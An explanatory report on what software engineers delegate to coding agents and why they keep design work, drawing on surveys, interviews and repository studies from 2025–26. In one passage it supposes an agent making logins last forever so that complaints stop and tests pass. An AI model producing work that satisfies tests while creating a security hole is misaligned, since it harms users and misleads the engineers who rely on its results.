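# Which programming tasks engineers hand to coding agents, and why they keep design work

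## What coding agents do and what delegating to them means

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a codebase (all the files that make up a program), runs commands and tests, and works through several steps on one instruction. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot are widely used examples. Delegating a task to an agent means letting it produce the work, though the engineer may still check the result before using it. Most professional developers now use agents at work. They tend to delegate tasks whose results they can check quickly, such as tests, documentation and small fixes, and to keep most decisions about what a system should do and how its parts should fit together.

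### One small request

Suppose an online shop's software contains a date parser, a function that turns the text a customer types into a date the program can use. The parser fails on "31/12/2026". An engineer tells an agent to find out why, fix the parser and make sure the tests pass.

The agent searches the codebase for the parser, opens the file that holds it and runs the tests. A test runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. One test fails, and the error message shows that the parser read the first number, 31, as the month. The agent edits the function, runs the tests again and repeats both steps until all the tests pass. It then presents a diff, which shows the lines added to and removed from the code. For a fix like this, the diff might be ten lines long.

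The engineer can now accept the change, ask for another attempt or throw it away. In a team, an accepted change usually goes into a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared codebase. A colleague reads the proposal and comments on it before the merge, which is called code review.

Engineers may also make smaller decisions while the agent works, because agents often ask permission before they run a command or open a file. These actions can do harm that never appears in the diff. A command can delete data, and reading the wrong file can expose a password. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked separately about approving actions and reviewing diffs. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

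### From autocomplete to agents

Earlier tools left most of these steps to the engineer. Autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines as the engineer types, so the engineer must first find the faulty function and start writing the fix. With a chat tool, the engineer pastes in the function and the error message, reads the answer, copies the corrected code back and runs the tests. An agent searches the code, edits it and runs the tests itself.

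Coding agents emerged as a category of tool in the first half of 2025, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. At their most independent, they can generate a complete pull request from a task description. In the study, commits (saved sets of changes) made with an agent's help were larger than those humans wrote alone.

Larger changes are harder to check. An autocomplete suggestion appears in a file the engineer already has open, so the engineer can often judge it at a glance. An agent may change a dozen files at once, including some the engineer has never read, and the engineer has to work out whether the changes fit together. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of respondents found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate. The respondents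 were volunteers, most of them in the United States, so these percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that the time and attention an engineer needs to decide whether an agent's output is acceptable can offset some of what the agent saves.

### How many developers use agents

The highest recent figure comes from JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including its own coding agent. It surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily.

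*Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports a lower figure from slightly earlier. In late April 2026, 59% of about 1,100 respondents used agents at work, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey. The presence of executives, researchers and students in the sample doesn't explain the gap with JetBrains' figure, because the share among full-stack developers alone was also 59%. Timing probably explains part of it, since use was rising fast. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January to 39% in May–July. JetBrains also had a far larger sample, set quotas by region and reweighted the answers to correct for respondents' familiarity with its own products. Its figure is probably the better estimate for professional programmers in mid-2026, although JetBrains sells agents and so has an interest in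 a high figure.

What people report can be checked against code. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as configuration files written for them and commits that name an agent as co-author. As of early April 2026, they estimated that 72–76% of projects started since late August 2025 had used an agent, against 26–33% of older ones. A trace shows only that somebody on a project used an agent at some point, not that every developer uses one regularly. Many of the new projects were also about AI agents, so their developers were more likely than most to use them.

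### Using an agent, letting it write, accepting the result

Survey questions often combine three things that an engineer would distinguish: using an agent, delegating work to it, and accepting its work with little checking. The engineer in the example might ask an agent why the parser fails and then write the fix by hand. That engineer has used an agent but delegated only the diagnosis. If the agent writes the fix, the engineer has delegated that too, however closely they read it afterwards. An engineer who sees the tests pass and merges the change without opening the diff has accepted the work almost unchecked.

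That could be a mistake even on a task this small. Suppose the agent made the parser read the day first only when the first number is too large to be a month. The parser would handle 31/12/2026 correctly and every test would pass, but it would still read a German customer's 03/04/2026 as the fourth of March. An engineer who read the diff would have a good chance of noticing the error.

Broad survey questions about "AI use" reveal little about what developers delegate to agents. In 2025, 79% of Stack Overflow's respondents used AI tools but only 31% used agents, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The site's 2026 survey combined the two in a single question about "AI tools or AI agents". Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) counts everyone who ticked any kind of tool, so a developer who occasionally consults a chatbot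 counts the same as one who hands over whole features. The answers about particular tools are more useful. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) puts the figure for coding agents at 66%, apparently as a share of AI users rather than of all respondents.

The share of code that agents write is lower than the share of developers who use them. In the same survey that found 90% weekly use, developers estimated that agents had fully generated about 47% of their work code in the previous month (JetBrains, *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). About 22% of developers put the share above 80%. Developers gave these estimates from memory and in broad bands, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%, so the 47% is best read as "around half".

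Accepting work unchecked is rarer still, as far as anyone has measured. In April 2026, 63% of Stack Overflow's respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 52% of the people Wu and colleagues surveyed carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. Many others presumably just check quickly that the output looks right, for example by running the program or skimming the diff. Full delegation usually means handing over a task with little or no checking, but survey respondents interpret the phrase differently. This affects how to interpret the often-repeated finding that most engineers at Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, fully delegate only a small part of their work.

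### Five levels of autonomy

A finer vocabulary comes from research on automation that long predates coding agents. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, supplied a scale that orders automation by who decides and who acts. The title refers to a familiar hazard of the higher levels: people who merely oversee a machine can lose track of what it is doing and struggle to step in when it fails. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, adapted the scale for a study of 448 developers at Microsoft. Applied to the date parser, it looks like this:

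| Level | Who decides and who acts | The date parser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | The engineer does both | The engineer finds and fixes the fault without AI |
| 2. Decision support | AI suggests; the engineer decides and acts | AI points out that the parser reads the month first; the engineer writes the fix |
| 3. Consensual | AI acts, but the result takes effect only once the engineer approves it | The agent writes the fix and runs the tests; the engineer reads the diff and merges it |
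| 4. Monitored | AI decides and acts; the engineer can veto | The agent merges its own fix and notifies the engineer, who can undo it |
| 5. Full automation | AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement | An agent notices the failing test overnight, fixes the parser and releases the new version |

The action boundary lies between levels 2 and 3, where AI moves from making suggestions to producing work that a person must approve. Past this boundary, an engineer reviews a fix instead of writing it. The decision-making boundary lies between levels 3 and 4, where approval becomes optional and a fix goes into the software unless someone objects.

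Some work falls between levels. A chat tool might write a new parser that the engineer then reworks line by line, which is more than a suggestion but less than a finished product. Choudhuri and colleagues placed answers describing such work between levels 2 and 3. They measured accepted autonomy, the highest level of independent action a developer says an AI may have on a task. They inferred it from developers' written answers about where they did and did not want AI, including where they wanted it to play the biggest role over the next one to three years. Developers may currently give AI more or less autonomy than they say they would accept.

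The scale also does not measure how carefully an engineer checks the code before signing off, as level 3 requires. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents admitted that they sometimes approve an agent's code without fully understanding it, because rewriting it themselves would take too long. An engineer who does this is formally at level 3, with the final say over every change, but has let the agent make part of the decision.

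### Why a test cannot settle a design

Fixing the parser is easy to delegate largely because the engineer can state the right answer in advance. Design work, by contrast, means deciding what a system should do and how its parts should fit together. It includes choosing the architecture and interfaces and making trade-offs between aims such as simplicity and speed.

Say the shop needs a new service to store customer records. The engineer could give each customer a single record with one address, which the program overwrites when the customer moves, or keep every address in a separate table with the dates when it applied. The single record is simpler, but it loses the old addresses. An agent can build either design, and both will pass tests that save a customer, change the address, and read the new address back.

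Eighteen months later, the finance department needs to show where certain customers lived when they placed their orders. If the engineer chose the single record, that information is gone. No test would have caught this on the day of the choice, because tests check only stated requirements, and nobody had stated this one. But the shop might just as easily never need an old address, in which case the separate table was wasted work and the shop has been holding personal data it didn't use.

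Engineers can test parts of a design early. They might fill a prototype with a million invented customer records and time a search. That test measures speed, but it can't show what the business will want to know in two years. By then, other programs rely on the format of the records, and changing it means rewriting those programs and moving live data. Developers in the Microsoft study likewise regarded design and planning as hard to reverse. The study's "Design & Planning" category also includes requirements and project management, so its results cover more than design work in the sense used here.

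Most programming tasks lie somewhere between the date parser and the customer records. To understand how engineers divide them, we need to know what they hand over, what they keep and why, and how much the ease of checking affects the split. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) offers a first indication of the effect of checking. When asked how far they trusted the output of AI tools or agents, 48.0% of 14,304 respondents said they trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3% trusted it for low-risk tasks only, and 6.6% for many tasks, including important decisions. Each respondent appears to have picked a single answer, so an engineer who cares about both verification and risk had to choose between them. The 48% therefore shows that checking is often developers' main concern, but not how much the stakes of a task matter to the same people.

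## How engineers at Anthropic choose what to delegate

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 about their use of Claude, its AI model, and interviewed 53 of them at length. The strongest models they could use were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have long since overtaken. The study is still useful because the interviewees explained why they delegate some tasks and keep others.

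The percentages come from the survey, while the reasons come almost entirely from the interviews. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, has no question about how people choose tasks or check results, only an optional box for explaining how much of their work they could fully delegate. Anthropic reports that the interviewees converged on a few criteria, but not how many people mentioned each one. The interviews therefore show what engineers consider, but provide little evidence of which considerations matter most. The questions covered chat tools as well as agents, although respondents said they mostly used Claude Code.

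### Reasons for handing a task over

One engineer called Claude "absolutely amazing" for any task where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". For example, if the online shop wanted a program that plans delivery routes so that no driver works more than eight hours, writing it might take days, but checking that a plan respects the limit would take only a few lines of code. By contrast, if the shop retries a card payment whenever the bank fails to respond, an engineer could raise the number of retries in a minute but might need an afternoon to work out whether a customer could ever pay twice.

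Another interviewee favoured tasks whose results they "can relatively easily sniff-check on correctness". A sniff check is less thorough than a review. If Claude writes a script that charts last month's orders, the engineer might compare the total with a figure they already know and glance at the axes. Checking has become a larger concern at the company since that interview. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce.

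Engineers also hand over code whose quality hardly matters. If the code is for throwaway debugging or research, one said, "it goes straight to Claude". An engineer trying to find out why a discount disappeared might have Claude add lines that print the contents of an order at each step of the checkout, then delete them after finding the fault. Nobody has to maintain those lines, so it doesn't matter if they are ugly. Mistakes in throwaway code can still matter, because a script that miscounts abandoned orders could lead the shop to redesign a checkout page that was working well.

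A short review is justified when stakes are low, because a mistake would do little damage, and when checking is easy, because the engineer would probably catch a mistake. Anthropic's interviewees cited both reasons, while respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 question about trust had to choose between them.

A task is also a good candidate if it is well defined or self-contained. One engineer lets Claude attempt any component that is "sufficiently decoupled from the rest" of a project, meaning it exchanges only a few clearly specified inputs and outputs with other code. The date parser, for example, takes in text and returns a date. Changing how the shop calculates prices, however, could affect the basket, invoices, refunds and tax reports, so the agent would have to understand more code and the engineer would have to review more. Self-contained tasks aren't always well defined, though. "Make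 the checkout page less cluttered" concerns a single page, but it is hard to tell when the job is done.

Some engineers use Claude for simple work in areas they don't know well. One described these as tasks where they have "low context" but think "the overall complexity is also low". Another knew little about Git, which records the history of a codebase, or Linux, the operating system many servers run on. Most of this engineer's infrastructure problems were not difficult, and Claude could handle them. For example, an engineer who has to undo a bad merge twice a year will look up the commands each time, but Claude can usually supply them.

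Engineers also delegate tasks that bore them. One interviewee said that the more exciting the task, "the more likely I am to not use Claude". The same person often found it easier to start a conversation with Claude than to start a task they felt resistance to. Engineers named documentation and testing as useful but tedious jobs that Claude helped them finish. Unlike the other criteria, boredom has no direct bearing on whether Claude will do the job well. Dull tasks are often repetitive, which can make errors easier to spot, but an engineer too bored to write fifty function descriptions may also not review them carefully.

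### When explaining takes longer than doing

The remaining criterion is whether a task is quicker to describe than to do. One engineer said of tasks likely to take less than ten minutes, "I'm probably not going to bother using Claude". Delegating takes some time even when the task is small. If an engineer can reword an error message in four minutes, but needs two minutes to write the instruction, three to wait for the agent and two to read the diff, delegating takes three minutes longer than doing it by hand. If a two-hour task needed the same seven minutes, delegating it would save almost two hours.

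The ten-minute rule is consistent with the finding that engineers delegate small fixes, because a fix that changes few lines of code can still take a long time. The correction to the date parser was perhaps ten lines, but an engineer who had never seen the parser might have spent an hour finding the fault, and the rule counts that time too. The threshold is one person's rule of thumb from August 2025, and a faster agent or one that needs less explanation would lower it.

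Another engineer said the biggest obstacle was probably the "cold start problem", meaning that Claude starts a task without much of what engineers know about their team's codebase. This engineer could have spent time adding that knowledge to the prompt, but preferred to do the work by hand.

Suppose a shop's code has two functions for calculating postage. The team stopped using the older one in spring, but nobody has deleted it because a partner company's system still relies on it. If no file records this, an agent told to add a new delivery zone might change the wrong function. The engineer could prevent the mistake with one sentence in the prompt, but may not realise it is needed, because people who have worked on a codebase for years rarely notice how much they take for granted.

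Because of the cold start, delegating may save no time even on a job that takes half a day, if an engineer has to explain six such facts before Claude can begin and then check that it respected all six. Written notes for the agent can save engineers from repeating the explanation for each task, as long as somebody keeps the notes up to date.

### What they keep

Interviewees consistently said they didn't use Claude for high-level or strategic thinking, or for design decisions that require organisational context or "taste". "I usually keep the high-level thinking and design," said one engineer, who delegated whatever they could, from new features to debugging. Claude can build an entire feature once a person has decided what it should do, so this engineer doesn't choose what to delegate by the size of the task.

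Organisational context is knowledge of the people and plans around a piece of software. Whether the shop should keep its customers' old addresses depends on what the finance department will ask for and what the company's lawyers think about storing personal data. An engineer may know both from a meeting. This is a more severe form of the cold start problem, because an agent could read every file in the codebase and find no record of that meeting.

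Anthropic doesn't define "taste", but engineers generally use the word for judgement about which of several workable solutions is best. The shop's payment code could report every failure with one general error or distinguish between an expired card, a refused payment and a broken connection. Both versions work, but a programmer with good taste has a sense of which one colleagues will find easier to work with, though they often can't prove it.

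Some engineers also keep conceptually difficult problems. The engineer who sends throwaway code straight to Claude does these by hand, along with design problems and debugging that needs a very specific kind of intervention. A problem can be hard without being a design problem. For example, a shop's software might sometimes let two customers buy the last item in stock at the same moment. The right result is obvious, but the fault depends on timing and may appear once in ten thousand orders, so an ordinary test would pass with or without a real fix. The interviewee didn't explain whether Claude had failed at such problems, whether its answers were too hard to check, or whether the difficult problems were the enjoyable ones.

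Many people called the boundary a "moving target", and design and planning made up a larger share of Claude Code transcripts in August 2025 than six months earlier. Later records still show a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This is stronger evidence than interviews alone because it doesn't depend on what engineers remember or like to believe about themselves. But "how to do it" can include design. A person who asks for somewhere to store customer records has decided what to build, but may have left Claude to choose whether addresses go in the customer record or in a separate table.

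### When the reasons conflict

An engineer who delegates work outside their own field saves the time it would take to learn that field, but may not be able to tell whether the result is right. Engineers who delegate simple tasks have to judge which tasks are simple, and people often misjudge this in a field they don't know. For example, undoing a merge in Git looks simple, but some of the commands that do it also discard other people's work. Someone unfamiliar with Git may see that the error message is gone and not notice that a colleague's changes were deleted.

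Anthropic's engineers differed on whether to use Claude for unfamiliar work. Some used it mainly at the edges of their expertise, where it saved them the most effort. Others stayed on familiar ground so that, as one put it, "I still have full understanding of what it's doing". A senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they credited to years of programming without AI.

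A security engineer gave the best argument for delegating only familiar kinds of work. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented but inexperienced engineer might have. Only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. Anthropic gives no details, but something similar could happen at the shop. If customers complained about having to log in repeatedly, the agent might make logins last forever. The complaints would stop and the tests would pass, but anyone who stole a customer's login could use it indefinitely.

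Engineers need less help with familiar work. One interviewee said that with such work "it's often faster for me to do it". The cold start problem makes delegation slower still, because the person who knows a codebase best also has the most unwritten knowledge to explain to the agent. Delegation therefore often saves the least time on the tasks an engineer is best able to check.

Unfamiliar work isn't always hard to check, either. One backend engineer, who normally worked on the parts of a system that users don't see, built a complex user interface by going back and forth with Claude. The result was better than the engineer could have produced alone, and the company's designers responded with "wait, you did this?" The designers could see the interface on screen and knew what a good one looked like. They might still have missed a fault that isn't visible, such as a button that a blind customer's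 screen reader can't find. But the case suggests that engineers can safely go further outside their expertise when they, or someone nearby, can judge the finished product.

Other interviewees used Claude both for work that engineers tend to delegate and for work they tend to keep. One "basically always" let it make the first attempt at a coding problem. Another told Claude what to track down when working in their own field, but elsewhere asked it for options and for things to research. On the previous section's scale of autonomy, this engineer gave Claude less power to act where they knew less, and used it more as an adviser. That is sensible, although someone who doesn't know a subject may not notice that the best option is missing from the list.

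The session records from 2025–26 give some support to the engineers who prefer to delegate work in areas they know. Anthropic found that the more a person knew about the subject of a session, the more often the session succeeded and the more work Claude did per instruction. Yet on coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers. Both findings can be true because an accountant who builds a tool for reconciling invoices knows the subject well without being a programmer. A session counted as successful if the person achieved what they set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests. A session that produced logins that never expire could meet that standard, so the figures probably miss some of the errors that worried the security engineer.

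A boring task can also be risky to delegate. Converting a million customer records to a new format is repetitive work that few people would enjoy, but a mistake could damage every record. Time and risk don't fully explain what engineers delegate, because an engineer may keep a task they enjoy even when Claude could do it well and the result would be simple to check. One interviewee found it more fulfilling to "put on some music and get in the zone" than to spend the day writing prompts.

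### How much they hand over

The survey asked how often people used Claude for each of eleven kinds of work. The most common daily uses were debugging (55% of respondents), understanding existing code (42%), and implementing new features (37%). People used Claude less often for high-level design and planning, data science, and front-end development.

Anthropic suggests that people were keeping design for themselves, whereas data science and front-end work were less common tasks. The interviews make this plausible, but the frequencies of use can't establish it, because an engineer who debugs all day and consults Claude once counts as a daily user, while one who plans a new system once a month, always with Claude's help, counts as a monthly user. Daily use also includes asking Claude questions about code, so it isn't always delegation.

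Respondents also estimated how Claude affected the time they spent on each kind of task and how much they produced. The gains they reported were smallest in design and planning. This may be because they kept the important decisions for themselves, or they may have kept those decisions because Claude was little help with them. Both explanations could be true, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

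More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, even though they used Claude in 59% of their work on average. The difference fits what many said about working closely with Claude and checking its output. The survey asked what percentage of their work they "could currently fully delegate to Claude", so respondents were estimating what was possible and may have actually delegated more or less.

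The questionnaire didn't define "fully delegate" either. An engineer who has Claude write half of their code, skims most of it, and never merges anything entirely unread should answer zero if full delegation means no checking, but could answer 40% if it allows a quick skim. Anthropic acknowledges that some respondents may have used the strict meaning and others the looser one. The answers also came in bands 20 percentage points wide, so someone who could delegate nothing ticked the same box as someone who could delegate nearly a fifth of their job. And "more than half" means that a large minority may have put the share above 20%.

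A newer measure from Anthropic shows more clearly who directs the work. It grades AI research and development tasks across the company by how much AI does and directs, on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic puts more than 90% of this work at or above the level called "AI collaborates", at which agents do large chunks under close human direction while people still make decisions and fit the pieces together. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February 2026, and does none of the measured categories fully autonomously. The 26% should not be read as an update of the older 0–20%, which is a personal estimate of how much work people could hand over. Neither figure measures how carefully anyone checks the results.

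On average, respondents said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their work with Claude themselves. They would have enjoyed the other 56%, or at least not minded it, so boredom can't be the main reason for everything they hand over. It may not explain the 44% either, because an engineer who finds 44% of the whole job dull would report the same figure after picking tasks for Claude at random. To show that engineers prefer to hand over dull work, the survey would have needed a matching question about the work they do without Claude.

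Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Examples included building interactive dashboards and tidying badly structured code. When engineers would never have done a job by hand, they have to judge whether the result is worth the time it takes to ask for it and check it, rather than compare prompting with doing the work themselves.

### How far to trust the study

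Anthropic recruited about half of the respondents, 68 people, by posting the survey in internal chat channels. It also picked 20 teams and messaged 207 of their members directly, of whom 64 (31%) replied. The 53 interviewees were the first to respond. Anthropic acknowledges that people who use Claude heavily or have strong views about it were probably quicker to answer. This makes the percentages less reliable, but affects the reasons engineers gave less. Answers from a few enthusiastic engineers can show that some people delegate dull work, but not how many do. These engineers may also have overlooked reasons that colleagues who seldom use Claude would readily think of.

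Anthropic asked respondents for their name, their team and when they joined the company, so employees were giving named opinions on their employer's main product. If this affected their answers, it most likely made them more favourable to Claude, which makes the low figures for full delegation easier to believe. The finding about design needs more caution, because engineers have their own reason to say that the work they keep requires taste: that work makes them hard to replace. There is no sign that they were insincere, but people can sincerely overrate their own contribution.

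Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covers a different Anthropic study, remarks that the company benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary because this attracts users and investors. Anthropic's own researchers designed the survey, conducted the interviews and chose which quotations to publish. But they also released the questionnaire, which makes the problems with "fully delegate" much easier to see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic went further with a separate internal survey on model use, giving an outside evaluator the questions and details of its follow-up with participants.

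Even accurate answers from these engineers might not describe engineers elsewhere. They had early access to new models and could ask the models' developers for help. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of Anthropic staff said a task that suits AI takes a quarter of the usual time or less with its help, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Part of that gap must come from differences in their jobs, since most US workers aren't programmers. Still, an engineer at a bank or a hospital, with older code and stricter rules about what an agent may read, could apply the same criteria as Anthropic's staff and delegate much less.

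## Which kinds of programming task go to agents

Anthropic's engineers have given their reasons for handing tasks to Claude, but their employer makes the tool. Two groups of researchers outside the AI companies have asked other developers about particular kinds of work. In late summer 2025, one group asked which tasks suit agents, and a year later the other asked how much independence developers give agents in each kind of work. In both sets of answers, tests and documentation rank near the top and high-level planning much lower. But developers differ so much that the kind of work is a poor guide to how closely any one of them will supervise an agent.

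### Turning written answers into counts

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) is a study of developers with at least three years of professional experience. To "vibe" is to accept an agent's code without reading it. Between August and October 2025 the researchers watched 13 developers work for about 45 minutes each and then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 developers in August and September.

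The 13 developers brought their own tasks, including a login system, a card game and a fault in a production test suite. The researchers had asked for tasks on which they would use an agent anyway, so the sessions provide little evidence about what these developers never hand over. However, all 11 who were building new features kept control of the design. Most of the evidence about kinds of task comes from the survey.

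Survey respondents described the last time they had used an agent, including what it did well and poorly, and then wrote which kinds of task they preferred to do with agents and which without. They answered in free text, so the researchers had to sort the answers into categories before counting them. One researcher listed 189 tasks from the answers and, with a colleague, merged them into 116 categories. The same researcher then reread the responses and noted, for each category, whether the respondent had described agents as suitable or unsuitable. For example, if someone wrote that an agent had done well on the tests but that they preferred to choose the architecture themselves, that response would add one to the suitable count for writing tests and one to the unsuitable count for high-level planning.

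After more merging, 59 categories appeared in at least five responses. These are eleven of them:

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small, simple or straightforward tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Boilerplate | 25 | 0 |
| Writing or updating documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
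| High-level planning, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic, or tasks that need domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

Boilerplate is standard code that hardly differs from one project to the next, such as the lines that connect a bookshop's website to its database. One respondent described it as code "we wish we didn't have to write in the first place". Business logic means the rules of the organisation that uses the software. For example, the shop might give regular customers 10% off everything except new books, because German law fixes their prices. The code that applies the discount then needs an exception that an agent couldn't work out from a list of prices.

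Huang and colleagues labelled a category "maybe suitable" if favourable mentions outnumbered unfavourable ones by at least 2.5 to 1, and "maybe unsuitable" if the reverse was true. They labelled everything in between "controversial", which in this table covers debugging and high-level planning. They admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. With a threshold of 1.5 to 1, debugging would have been labelled "maybe suitable" and planning "maybe unsuitable".

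Planning drew 36 mentions, more than any other kind of task, and over a third of them were favourable. Anthropic's interviewees were much more united in keeping design for themselves. This may be partly because people differ on what counts as using an agent for planning. One respondent preferred to plan without AI but used it anyway to avoid blind spots, and never let an agent plan alone.

The rows also describe different kinds of things. Writing tests is an activity, while "simple" and "complex" describe difficulty and can apply to any activity. "Replacing human expertise or decisions" isn't a task, and the 12 people in that row wrote that a person has to stay involved, or that human expertise still matters, whatever the agent is working on.

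Many respondents thought an agent could suit a task and still need correcting. Twenty favoured agents for all or most of their work, but 23 thought agents unsuitable for producing code in one go, without changes or checks. Only five thought them suitable for that. One person, asked which tasks they preferred to do with agents, answered "Everything" but wrote elsewhere, "It just does not one shot things".

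### Mentions and success rates

The counts show how many people mentioned something, not how often agents succeed at it. At least 78 of the 99 respondents wrote nothing about writing tests that the researchers could count. The 19 who were favourable may have had agents that wrote good tests, or they may dislike writing tests enough to accept mediocre ones. The totals don't show which, because the researchers combined answers about how an agent had performed with answers about what people preferred.

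The sample leans towards people who like AI tools. Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 GitHub users who had recently contributed to, bookmarked or copied certain projects, most of them connected with AI, including Claude Code and other coding agents. About 6% replied. The researchers removed people who didn't qualify and five who appeared to have used GPT-4.1 to write their answers, which left 99 respondents. They wanted people who were having some success with agents, to learn what worked. This makes the unfavourable counts more informative than the favourable ones, because the 15 respondents who said agents are unsuitable for business logic are unlikely to simply dislike AI.

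Respondents had also already chosen which tasks to give an agent. When asked how suitable agents had been for their most recent task, 92 of the 99 picked one of the top three points on a six-point scale, and nobody picked either of the bottom two. Such ratings are to be expected from experienced people who don't give an agent work they think it will do badly.

Records of accepted code come closer to a success rate. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that projects merged 84.0% of agents' pull requests for chores (routine upkeep), 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for making code run faster. This order fits the survey, in which documentation had no unfavourable mentions and writing fast code had nine unfavourable and three favourable ones. But projects still merged more than half of the agents' attempts at faster code, so mostly unfavourable mentions don't mean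 that agents usually fail at a task.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure, because reviewers may be less strict about documentation than about code. A clumsy paragraph in a help file annoys a reader, but a bad change to the shop's search function could slow down every customer. Developers also choose which jobs to give an agent. If they hand over only the easier performance problems, the acceptance rate for performance work in general would be lower than 55.4%.

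### Easy and hard versions of the same job

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Huang and colleagues split it by difficulty. Simple refactoring, such as tidying up a file, had 14 favourable mentions and no unfavourable ones. Refactoring of no stated difficulty had 18 favourable and three unfavourable. Complex refactoring, such as changing the structure of a whole project, had one favourable and four unfavourable. Five mentions are very few, and if two of the unfavourable ones had been favourable, the majority would have been favourable too. Still, the direction is what one would expect, since few engineers would supervise renaming a confusing variable in the date parser in the same way as splitting the shop's software into separate services, though both are refactoring.

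Debugging follows a similar pattern. Simple fixes had 12 favourable mentions and three unfavourable ones, while debugging in general had 12 and eight. One respondent found an agent highly effective "when I could point it to a specific failing test". The fault in the date parser is of this kind, since the test shows both that the code is wrong and when it has been fixed. Another respondent said that language models often caused more problems than they found. People who wrote only "debugging" may have had different kinds of fault in mind, which would help explain why they disagreed.

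People decide whether a task was "simple" or "complex" partly by how it turned out. One respondent who never finished a task with an agent explained that "my use case is complicated". That may be true, but developers also have a reason to call a task complex when the agent fails, and may decide it was simple if the agent succeeds. The lopsided counts for simple and complex tasks are therefore true by definition to some extent. An engineer who wants to use these counts has to judge a task's difficulty before starting it.

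A developer in the observed group had used agents to convert a project to React, a popular library for building web pages. It took three days instead of the two weeks he would have needed alone, and he didn't think anyone had found a bug since. This was a big task, the kind respondents mostly thought unsuitable for agents (seven mentions to one). Huang and colleagues suggest that it worked because React is common and the old code served as a guide to the new. The existing pages would also have given him something to compare the new ones with.

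Fitting new code into old code caused more trouble, with 17 unfavourable mentions and three favourable ones. One respondent's agent "often wrote custom code for pre-existing functions in core libraries". In the shop, that might mean a second function for formatting prices, because the agent didn't know about the first. Both would work at first, but a year later somebody would change how one of them displays euros and forget to change the other. This is the problem Anthropic's engineer called a cold start, and it can spoil a task that sounds simple.

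A task can also be easy to check and still go badly. Another observed developer had tried about 30 times to get an agent to make an animated website banner. He could see at a glance that each attempt was wrong, but couldn't put into words what he wanted. Respondents were also lukewarm about using agents for the details of a page's appearance (nine favourable mentions, four unfavourable). Quick checking lets the developer throw away a bad result at once, but it doesn't help the agent produce a good one.

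Opinions of agents were mostly favourable for following well-defined plans (28 favourable mentions and two unfavourable) and entirely unfavourable for vague or open-ended tasks (seven mentions). So an engineer can sometimes make a task suitable for an agent by deciding more of it in advance. "Improve the returns page" is too vague, but an agent can carry out "Add a menu of these five reasons to the returns page and save the choice with the order". The engineer has then already done the part that needed knowledge of the business.

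All of these answers are from 2025, when the people Huang and colleagues observed were mostly using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. One respondent wrote that developers had needed to break tasks into small pieces a few months earlier, but that new models were "surprisingly good at developing even larger tasks". The unfavourable counts for big and complex tasks are therefore probably the most outdated.

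### A second survey, a year later

Wu and colleagues collected responses in August and September 2026. Half of their respondents had been using agents for a year or less, so many had started after Huang and colleagues ran their survey. They also had less programming experience than Huang and colleagues' respondents. The largest group in the newer survey had three to five years of experience, whereas half of those in the earlier one had worked as developers for ten years or more.

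The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and other social media, and then through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They offered six dollars for a valid response. They received 583 submissions and discarded nearly two-thirds of them, leaving 203. They first removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, careless or otherwise invalid, including five that identified themselves as bots or language models. They then removed 251 that had taken less than 13 minutes, because the typical pilot participant had needed 24. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses and rejected seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

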